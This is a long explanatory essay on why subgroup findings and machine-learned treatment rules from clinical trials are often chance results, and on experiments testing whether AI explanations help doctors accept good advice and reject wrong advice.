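This number is easy to calculate for the if-then lists of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a trial records 50 features, as the depression trial did, and the search allows ten cut-offs for each. A condition may use one feature, or two joined by AND or OR.

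| Type of condition | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 50 features × 10 cut-offs × 2 directions | 1,000 |
| Two features | 1,225 pairs × 100 pairs of cut-offs × 8 forms (4 with AND, 4 with OR) | 980,000 |
| Total | | 981,000 |

Half of these conditions are redundant. "Under 60 AND normal kidney function" divides patients into the same two groups as its opposite, "60 or over OR reduced kidney function". That leaves 490,500 distinct ways to split the patients. The depression trial compared three treatments, so there are six ways to give the two groups different treatments, and about 2.9 million possible one-line rules. A psychiatrist who reads the finished list sees four features but not the rules that were rejected.

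Suppose that none of the 50 features affects which treatment works better. On average, about 5% of the splits, or 24,500, would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and the search would pick one of the most extreme. How extreme depends on how much the splits overlap. If they amount to 1,000 independent comparisons, each dividing a trial of 2,000 patients in half, and response rates are near 50%, the largest gap between the two halves' treatment effects would typically be about 15 percentage points. One drug might then appear better by 7 or 8 points in one half and worse by as much in the other.

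Zhang and colleagues present such rules as hypotheses. They describe a cycle in which researchers derive a rule from data, clinicians scrutinise it, and researchers collect new data to test it. A prescriber who later finds the rule in a paper or computer program needs to know which of these steps it has been through.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known demonstration of a subgroup finding produced by chance comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 9.4% of the patients assigned aspirin died of vascular causes within one month, compared with 11.8% of the others. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign and combined the two signs with the least promising results.

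| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Total | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, while it seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

Researchers often claim a subgroup effect because a treatment's benefit is significant in one group and not in the other. That comparison is unreliable because a small group may contain too few patients to show a benefit. An interaction test compares the two groups' effects directly. But the star-sign subgroup would pass this test too, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 based on the death counts. An ordinary interaction test assumes that the researchers chose the groups before seeing the results. Here they chose the worst two of twelve signs, which is one of 66 possible pairs. The list search above chooses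 from more than 7,000 times as many splits.

Doctors would not withhold aspirin from patients because they are Geminis, but a chance finding is harder to dismiss when it involves a feature that doctors take seriously, such as sex. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 patients, only 179 of them women, who had recently had a mini-stroke. Aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. The FDA approved it for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998. The investigators had not predicted which sex would benefit more, according to Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging subgroup claims. Later studies did not reproduce the difference, but for years many doctors followed a very readable rule, "aspirin for men", and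 denied women the drug.

### How often published subgroups hold up

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) checked 117 subgroup claims that appeared in the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the trial researchers had planned 13 in advance and had adjusted just one for the number of tests. Other researchers had tried to reproduce only five, and none of the attempts found a significant difference.

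Five attempts are too few to show how often published subgroups are false. A later trial can also miss a real difference. If a trial divides evenly into two subgroups, the difference between their treatment effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so researchers need four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the overall effect. But Wallach and colleagues also found that every effect shrank towards zero when meta-analyses combined the original trials with others, as would happen if the first estimates were partly luck.

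Newer evidence from cancer research is similar. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 trials from 2004 to 2020. These trials evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for the number of tests. Testing that many effects at the 5% level would produce about 200 false findings on average if no real differences existed. Researchers claimed differences between subgroups in 55 trials, 29 of which reported no interaction test.

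Trials that missed their main goal examined about two more subgroup effects than successful ones, perhaps because some researchers hoped to salvage a disappointing result. Sherry and colleagues add that others may only have been checking that a treatment worked consistently. They also describe the ARTIST trial, which found no overall difference between two treatments after surgery for stomach cancer, although chemoradiotherapy seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial, ARTIST 2, enrolled such patients and found no advantage for chemoradiotherapy over chemotherapy.

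Some subgroup claims have visible warning signs. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* identified five strong subgroup claims in follow-up papers on one trial. Two used cut-offs of 5.275 for resistance in the lungs' blood vessels and 503.85 for a blood marker of heart strain. Such precise figures probably came from the trial's own data, since clinicians normally use round numbers. Another claim was that patients who received higher doses did better, but patients who can tolerate a higher dose may already be healthier. One paper reported that patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gained the most lung capacity, while another reported that the drug did not significantly reduce repeated worsening in the same group.

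Most readers will need more than the rule itself to notice such problems, and researchers do not always provide that information. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found 11 trials with claimed subgroup effects, three of which reported interaction tests.

### What each safeguard can establish

If researchers name one subgroup before they see the results and test it at the 5% level, chance alone will produce a false finding 5% of the time. Sherry and colleagues found that cancer trials examined a median of eight features. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is about 34%. Peto therefore gives some extra weight to a single planned subgroup with a predicted direction. One such prediction was that clot-dissolving drugs would help heart attack patients more the sooner they were treated. But Peto warns that a protocol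 listing several subgroups can still give badly wrong answers.

Researchers searching for a subgroup cannot name it in advance, but they can fix the steps of the search. Lipkovich and colleagues expect them to specify the data preparation, the models, the settings and how they select features. Schandelmaier and colleagues cite research showing that later statements that the steps were fixed in advance are not always reliable, so a time-stamped plan is better evidence.

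Recording the number of candidates lets readers allow for the size of the search. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 490,500 splits, this gives a threshold of about one in ten million. In the trial of 2,000 patients, the gap between the two halves' effects would have to reach about 24 points to meet it. This is too strict, because moving a cut-off from 60 to 61 hardly changes the groups, but without the count a reader cannot make even a rough allowance. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which researchers tested more than 20 features, and patients taking low-dose aspirin seemed to benefit less. When a later trial randomised surgical patients to low or high doses, the low-dose group did better.

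The recorded count can also be too low, because researchers may try several outcomes, time points or statistical methods before settling on one. Lipkovich and colleagues say that analysts often make such decisions as they go along and rarely report them.

Estimating the effect in different patients from those used in the search removes the bias from picking the best-looking subgroup. In the example with no real differences, the 15-point gap would average zero when estimated again in a fresh half of the data. But the estimate is less precise. Setting aside half of the 2,000 patients raises the standard error of the gap from 4.5 to 6.3 points and leaves only half for the search. The estimate is trustworthy only if nothing about the second group influenced the search. Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues call such influence data leakage and warn that it makes models look better than they are.

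Researchers can use every patient's data for both searching and testing by dividing the data into five parts, searching for a rule in four, measuring the result in the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing once. But each search may return a different rule, so the average result measures how well the procedure works. The rule a doctor is reading may perform better or worse than that average.

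Shuffling the treatment labels tests whether the search would have found an equally large gain in noise. Researchers subtract any average difference between the drugs, then randomly reassign the labels among the patients, which breaks any link between patients' features and which drug works better for them. They rerun the whole search, record its best apparent gain, and repeat the shuffle and search perhaps 1,000 times. The finding is unconvincing if 300 of the shuffled datasets yield a gain as large as the real one, but chance is an unlikely explanation if only four do. This approach accounts for overlap between candidate subgroups, but it works only if a computer can repeat every step, including any choices the analysts made by eye. Even a convincing result shows only that patients probably differ in how they respond to the drugs, and the search may still have chosen the wrong feature to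 separate them.

Resampling shows how much the rule depends on particular patients. Researchers draw new samples from the trial's patients, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeat the search on each sample. If kidney function appears in 90 of 100 rules but its cut-off varies widely, a doctor has reason to trust the feature more than the cut-off. A strong chance pattern in the original data will also recur in samples drawn from it, so a stable rule may still not describe a real subgroup. An unstable rule can still be useful, for example when the search switches between two closely related measurements that identify nearly the same patients.

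A new trial provides the most direct evidence because its patients could not have influenced the search. It can also test the complete rule as doctors would use it.

### Criteria for believing a subgroup

The ICEMAN instrument turns several of these considerations into a rating. Its developers surveyed 150 publications, chose criteria with a panel of experts and tested drafts on 17 potential users, as they explain in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). For a single trial, users answer five questions:

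| Question | Least credible answer | Most credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference? | They thought of it afterwards or predicted the opposite | An earlier protocol states the correct direction |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Earlier evidence points the other way | A related trial found a similar, significant difference |
| How well does an interaction test rule out chance? | p above 0.05 | p of 0.005 or less |
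| Did they test few features or allow for the number? | They tested many, for example more than ten, without adjustment | They tested three or fewer, listed in a protocol, or adjusted for the number |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They picked the cut-off that gave the best result | They analysed the full range of values |

The overall rating runs from very low (a probability below 25% that the difference is real) to high (above 75%). A claim with two answers in the least credible column is usually rated no higher than low, however good its other answers are. For claims rated low or very low, the manual advises doctors to rely on the trial's overall result for all patients.

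One worked example concerns tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. The risk of death from bleeding fell by 32% when patients received the drug within an hour of injury and by 21% when they received it between one and three hours, but rose by 44% when they received it later. The interaction test gave a p-value below 0.0001, and the researchers had fixed the time limits in their protocol. The manual rates the finding as only moderately credible because there was little earlier evidence, but still recommends using the separate estimates for each group while acknowledging the uncertainty. A subgroup analysis can therefore reasonably support a readable rule, in this case to give the drug within three hours.

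Sherry and colleagues applied ICEMAN to the 101 differences claimed in cancer trials. They rated 94 as low or very low in credibility, seven as moderate and none as high.

The depression list would also score poorly. Its rationale came after the search, and the algorithm chose among a great many candidates and picked the cut-offs that worked best. Almost any rule from a broad search would get the same answers, even a true one. ICEMAN's developers acknowledge that their questions may not cover everything relevant to algorithms that discover subgroups, and they include an optional question for other considerations. Results from shuffled data and a held-out estimate could count there. The developers do not know how well the ratings predict replication, because so few researchers attempt to replicate subgroup findings.

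Analysts get the most credible result by using the whole range of BMI or age, but a readable rule that doctors can apply by hand usually needs a cut-off. Researchers can do both if they first show that the treatment effect changes steadily with BMI and then choose a convenient cut-off for the clinic.

The 2020 PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement by David Kent and colleagues starts with patients' overall risk. In risk modelling, researchers combine many prognostic features into one score and compare the treatment's absolute benefit at different levels of risk, which replaces dozens of comparisons with one. In effect modelling, researchers estimate directly how features change the treatment's effect, as most searches for treatment rules do. The statement recommends more caution with effect modelling because of the danger of false findings, and favours features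 with strong earlier evidence.

Peto likewise prefers to apply the overall proportional benefit to each patient's own risk. This works well for deciding who gains enough from a toxic or expensive drug, but less well for choosing between two drugs that suit different people. In the invented trial, young non-smokers have the best average response, followed by older non-smokers, young smokers and older smokers. Drug A is better for both young groups and drug B for both older groups, so the better drug alternates down the ranking, and a risk score would hide the predictive feature, age.

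Regulators generally treat unplanned subgroups as exploratory. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics in use since 1998, states that conclusions based only on exploratory subgroup analyses are unlikely to be accepted. In its 2019 guideline on subgroups, the European Medicines Agency asks companies to consider in advance which features might plausibly change the effect, and is especially sceptical of attempts to rescue a failed trial by finding a subgroup. Yet Sherry and colleagues note that regulators have sometimes approved cancer drugs for all patients because of a good result in a subgroup, and have sometimes limited approval to a subgroup even though the trial succeeded overall.

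Companies have begun to formalise the exploratory work. *WATCH* (Sechidis, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets out four steps: planning the analysis, preparing the data, exploring how effects vary, and having experts from several disciplines assess the results. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) recommends that WATCH users record the outside evidence for each possible predictive feature before they analyse the trial, and avoid describing the results as confirmed. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) describes a workflow in which researchers first test hypotheses they specified in advance, with a limit on the rate of false findings. They then estimate the value of an individual treatment rule, using different patients to find the rule and to evaluate it. A company could use WATCH on an early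 trial to generate hypotheses and this second workflow to test them in a later one.

Guideline panels need simpler criteria, and *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* proposes three conditions for adopting a subgroup: the trial showed a benefit overall, the researchers recorded the feature before randomisation, and an interaction test found a meaningful difference. It treats a p-value below 0.05 as sure evidence of a difference and one up to 0.15 as plausible, whereas ICEMAN treats a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 as probably due to chance. The first condition would exclude the age rule in the invented trial, because the two drugs performed equally well overall. Lipkovich and colleagues criticise this condition because it conflicts with the purpose of personalised medicine. The condition makes more sense when a company compares a new drug with placebo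 than when a doctor chooses between two established drugs.

### Explanations that come afterwards

A plausible mechanism is weak evidence for a subgroup if someone proposed it after seeing the result. Suppose a blood pressure drug seems to work better in older patients. A doctor might explain that it counteracts the stiffening of ageing arteries. If it had seemed to work better in younger patients, the same doctor might have explained that their arteries can still relax. Both explanations sound reasonable, so neither helps distinguish a real subgroup from a chance one.

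A prediction made before the results are known, unlike an explanation devised afterward, can be contradicted by them. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial in septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The researchers predicted that vasopressin would have a larger advantage over norepinephrine in more severe cases. Instead, it appeared to have a larger advantage in less severe cases, where it reduced the risk of death by 26%. The interaction test was not significant (p = 0.10), and the failed prediction further weakened the case for a real difference between the subgroups. If the researchers had not stated their prediction in advance, they could have offered a mechanism for the opposite result.

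It is easier to invent a physiological explanation for a treatment rule when the rule is readable. Few people would try to explain why a formula with 24 features favours one drug, but it is easy to think of a reason when the rule has two familiar features. That familiarity also helps doctors reject absurd rules, such as one based on star signs. A prescriber who hears a convincing mechanism should still ask whether anyone wrote it down before the analysis.

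### Readable rules and disclosed searches

A rule can be readable or unreadable, and its developers can disclose or conceal the search that produced it. What a prescriber is able to defend depends on both:

| | Search disclosed | Search not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | Can name the deciding feature and cite evidence that it matters | Can name the deciding feature but cannot tell whether chance selected it |
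| Unreadable rule | Can cite evidence for the rule but may not know what decided this patient's treatment | Has only the developer's assurance |

Most prescribers would want both a readable rule and an account of the search that produced it. If they could have only one, the better choice would depend on who was asking about the treatment. A readable rule gives a clearer answer to a patient who wants to know why her sister takes a different drug, but an expert witness who has to say whether the difference between the sisters is real needs the evidence for it. If that evidence is good, it seems more important than readability, because a clear reason can be false. In the 1980s, for example, a doctor could have given a woman a clear but false reason for not prescribing her aspirin.

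Disclosing how a subgroup was found does not make a bad search defensible. If the developers reveal that they tried half a million splits and checked none of them in new patients, the prescriber learns that the rule is probably unsafe to follow. A prescriber who cannot read the rule may also miss an exception, such as a sepsis patient on beta-blockers.

A readable summary of a flexible model can look more transparent than it is. Lipkovich and colleagues describe a procedure that fits a penalised regression in each treatment group and then a small tree to the estimated effects. The resulting subgroup may have only two cut-offs, but with 50 features and two treatments, the regressions estimate 100 coefficients before the tree is fitted. A reader who judged the size of the search by the tree alone would greatly underestimate it. The developers would need to disclose the first stage too, including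 how they set the penalties, and evaluate the two stages together.

Once researchers have a two-line treatment rule, they can test it like any other. If it performs well in a new trial, doctors who follow it no longer depend on the opaque model used to find it.

### Who can check the search

Vollmer and colleagues recommend that developers of medical AI make their code and software available and be open about how data and results move through their organisation. They believe this openness will help build trust, but they do not test this. Good disclosure should sometimes reduce trust, because prescribers need their trust to vary with the quality of the evidence. For example, Sherry and colleagues could rate most subgroup claims as weak partly because the trial reports gave the number of subgroups examined.

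Disclosure also makes nobody accountable unless someone competent examines what developers disclose. Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues warn that readers of medical journals often cannot appraise machine learning papers and that peer reviewers may not be equipped to either. Code and data are also often unavailable. They cite a review of machine learning conference papers from 2017 to 2019, in which only 21% of those about healthcare shared their code and 55% used publicly available data.

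Few GPs could audit a search even with the code. A statistician with the code and data could rerun it, shuffle the labels and look for data leakage. Regulators can demand material that a company would not publish, though the details that the FDA recommends giving to clinicians do not include the number of rejected rules. Guideline panels can compare the subgroup with results from other trials. According to *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, the reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues recommendations on screening and prevention, already ask when researchers specified a subgroup and whether they limited the number of analyses.

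Developers are responsible for keeping a complete record, the statistician for checking it, and the panel for deciding that the evidence justifies a recommendation. The prescriber can reasonably rely on their work but remains responsible for deciding whether the rule suits the patient. This division of responsibility fails if everyone assumes that someone else did the checking. For example, a panel might rely on a journal's peer review when the reviewers never saw the code. A published report that names the checkers and lists what they examined would let a prescriber see whether the checking was done.

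A prescriber can ask some useful questions without reading any code:

1. Did the researchers name this subgroup, and the direction of the difference, before they saw the results?
2. How many features, cut-offs, outcomes and methods did they try?
3. Does the reported benefit come from patients who played no part in the search?
4. Has an independent group tested the rule, and were its patients like mine?

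### Whether validation makes the search irrelevant

Defenders of validation can object that only the fourth question matters, and they are right when a rule has been tested in a large enough randomised trial. If such a trial shows that patients do better under the rule, it makes no difference how the rule was found. But many validation studies are small, and then the history of the search affects what their results mean.

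Suppose a trial of 400 patients tests whether drug A is better than drug B in a subgroup of 200, with 100 on each drug. Response rates are near 50%. If A is truly better by 10 percentage points, the trial has only about a 30% chance of showing a significant benefit. If the drugs are equally good, it has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that A is better. A much larger trial with a stricter threshold might raise the first chance to 95% and lower the second to 0.1%. The table shows how likely the benefit is to be real after a positive result, for two searches.

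| Search that produced the subgroup | Before the trial | After a positive small trial | After a positive large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, with no safeguards | 2% | 20% | 95% |
| Narrow, with strong earlier evidence | 50% | 92% | Over 99% |

The starting probabilities are only illustrative, but the pattern holds more generally. How a subgroup was found hardly matters after the large trial, but after the small one, the same positive result means that the first subgroup is probably false and the second is probably real.

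The record of the search also helps when the validation patients differ from the people a doctor treats. If the trial excluded patients over 75, the record can show whether anyone of that age contributed to the rule. It can also show that the validation patients came from the same hospitals as the original ones, in which case validation could miss an error like the one about asthma.

Developers can also repeat the original problem at the validation stage. If they test 20 worthless rules in separate small trials, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. A prescriber who hears only about a rule that passed would think it had been tested fairly.

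## Whether explanations improve prescribing decisions

Even a treatment rule that has passed a large trial will be wrong for some patients. How much it helps depends on whether doctors follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many people expect explanations to help with both. Experiments on this question measure up to four outcomes, which reports often merge:

1. Stated trust: doctors say that they trust the tool or find the explanation useful.
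2. Willingness to follow advice: doctors move towards the recommendation.
3. Correct decisions: doctors choose the better treatment more often.
4. Rejection of wrong advice: doctors overrule the tool when it is mistaken.

An explanation can lead doctors to choose the better drug more often while making them less likely to catch a tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool chooses between two drugs and is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only its recommendations follow 70% of them, regardless of whether they are right. They choose the better drug for 62 patients, 56 by following good advice and 6 by overruling bad advice. If a persuasive explanation raises the share they follow to 90% for good and bad advice alike, they choose the better drug for 74 patients but overrule only 2 of the 20 mistakes. If the tool were right for only 40 patients, the same explanation would lower the number of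 better choices from 46 to 42. Doctors can outperform the tool only if they overrule more bad recommendations than good ones. With the tool that is right for 80 patients, doctors who followed 90% of the good advice and 50% of the bad would choose the better drug for 82.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and one in three was wrong. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), fair (0.5) or the worst (0), and a clinician's score for each patient was the experts' rating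 of the chosen drug.

Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes. The feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The heuristic explanation gave relevant prescribing advice, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

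| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Features | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Heuristics | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.36 without a recommendation. Correct advice did not significantly improve their score, and wrong advice made their choices worse. Across all the scenarios with advice, they again averaged 0.36, although they would have scored 0.67 by always taking the top recommendation.

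Clinicians scored significantly below the unaided average only when they received wrong advice with a feature explanation. Scores for wrong advice did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, so this result does not prove that explanations make bad advice more dangerous, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The experiment showed no sign that explanations protected clinicians from mistakes, and whether they did harm remains an open question.

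Clinicians' stated trust in the recommendations also did not match their behaviour. Those who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, replied that agreement with experts is only one aim of prescribing. Patients care about particular side effects, and a clinician who prescribes a drug that the patient can afford has not necessarily chosen badly. McCradden also suggested that the feature explanation might have been persuasive because it combined facts about the patient much as a clinician would. It could therefore look like a complete clinical judgement, even though the model predicted only whether patients would stay on the drug. McCradden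 proposed making clear which single aim a model serves and leaving the clinician to weigh it against the others.

This reply explains why a clinician might reasonably ignore a correct recommendation. It is less convincing for incorrect recommendations, because experts had rated those drugs as poor choices for medical reasons, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

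### Doses in intensive care

In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis described on a screen. For each patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the features that had influenced it most.

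The AI suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The explanation made no noticeable difference to how far doctors followed the advice. Nobody knows the best doses in sepsis, so the experiment could not show whether the shifts were improvements.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. When asked what evidence mattered for using such a system, they rated randomised trials somewhat higher than observational studies.

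*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same research group, used a simulated ward with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients, 38 doctors assessed the patient, chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from administering it. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the recommendation being stopped.

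This is the most encouraging result on whether doctors reject wrong advice, but the conditions made rejecting it easier. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had already committed to their own doses, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool on new patients. In a dermatology experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 GPs disagreed with wrong AI advice.

Every recommendation on the simulated ward came with four explanations, so there was no group without them for comparison. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked, which gives some indication of whether they used the explanations. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received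 about 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors may have recognised the extreme doses from their own knowledge, without needing the explanations.

### Doctors who believed in a false subgroup

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) comes closer to the problem of chance subgroups. Its participants, who were recruited through an online survey platform and reported working as doctors, had to treat an invented disease with an unproven drug. For each of 60 patients, they saw a meaningless AI label indicating high or low sensitivity to the drug, decided whether to give it, and learned whether the patient recovered.

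In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, with 118 participants, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug.

| | Working drug: high label | Working drug: low label | Useless drug: high label | Useless drug: low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
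| Judged effectiveness, out of 100 | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors' initial trust in the labels was reasonable, because nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. But after 60 patients, they still believed in a difference that did not exist, and most also thought an ineffective drug worked.

In the first experiment, the labels could seem correct because doctors acted on them. Doctors gave the drug to more of the patients with the high label, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, the doctors had to compare treated patients who had the high label with treated patients who did not. A prescriber who follows a false treatment rule in practice faces the same difficulty, with fewer patients and slower results.

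Vinas and colleagues gave participants no explanations, so their experiments did not test whether explanations would have helped. The participants also did not see patients' medical histories, which real doctors could use to question a label.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used restored little of the lost accuracy.

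Bihorac also describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors with access to accurate AI suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. One wrong suggestion supported its diagnosis with a nerve and muscle test that was not in the patient's file. A doctor could have caught that error without knowing how the AI works, by checking the explanation against the file.

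Expertise seems to offer some protection against persuasive explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used a dermatology tool that gave plain-language explanations. The explanations were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, but still had some effect on them.

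### Doctors who ignore good advice

Overruling a tool too often also harms patients. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ignoring correct advice reduced clinicians' accuracy more than trusting wrong advice did, and that marks on the image helped them make better decisions. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, described in Medical Economics, found that people and AI did better together when the people were better than the AI, but that adding a person to check the AI's work lowered performance when the AI was better.

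Advice can improve prescribing decisions even without an explanation. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), researchers gave medical students a prescribing task and varied their access to AI advice and how they were paid. AI advice reduced overtreatment by up to 62%, and the reduction was largest when students lost money for overtreating.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

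In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

Clinicians also prefer explanations in clinical language. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery, before and after seeing a tool's advice. They accepted more of the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart of each feature's contribution, but greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is right.

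Familiar explanations may also reassure doctors for the wrong reason. The heart clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another was pleased that the chart gave the most weight to a blood marker of heart strain, because that matched the clinician's own first guess. When an explanation matches a doctor's first guess, the doctor has little reason to look further, even if both are wrong.

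In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians said they had little legal or organisational support when they were uncertain about a tool or it made an error. Eight clinicians are too few to show how common these views are, even in the Netherlands, and Mingels stresses that clinicians' needs depend on their role and setting. For example, *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which pathologists wanted general facts about a tool, such as what data it had learned from and how cautious it was.

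Patients may want different explanations than physicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

These studies measure what people like or accept. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a questionnaire item on whether clinicians think an explanation would help them justify a decision to patients and colleagues. Asking the patients and colleagues how good the justification was would be a more direct test.

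### Telling doctors when a tool is likely to be wrong

Developers can tell users how reliable a recommendation is without explaining how the tool reached it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this for physicians. It cites an experiment with 272 participants in which showing a tool's record on similar past cases improved decisions, but showing its overall accuracy did not.

Those participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, according to the original paper, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues' *Beyond Predictions* (2025). Each made 40 judgements about whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

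| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, which the researchers had recruited separately. A simple confidence score helped about as much as the record on similar cases.

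*Beyond Confidence Scores* also states that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, though the original results give little support for this. Participants followed the reliability figure they saw, so it helped them only when it was accurate. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw a misleadingly high figure of either kind followed the advice more often than those who saw only the recommendation, and those who saw a low figure followed it less often. The difference between the two kinds of figure was not significant in either case.

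Such figures would be harder to produce for treatment rules, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the other drug. The closest equivalent would be the estimated benefit among similar patients, with its margin of error. With a flexible model, a doctor could learn from this that the estimate drew on few patients taking beta-blockers, for example.

Showing similar cases or opposing arguments may also encourage doctors to think before accepting advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of AI explanations for scans and found the most consistently positive results for methods that use examples or contrasts. Seeing the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy in one experiment, and seeing similar cases improved it in another. But these experiments had only 10 and 16 participants. A larger one, with 118, measured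 outcomes such as trust and satisfaction.

### Explanations after the fact and readable rules

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that after-the-fact explanations of a model's output are unreliable for individual cases. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the output but not which feature of that area mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that these methods can help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but for decisions about individual patients they would rely on thorough validation instead.

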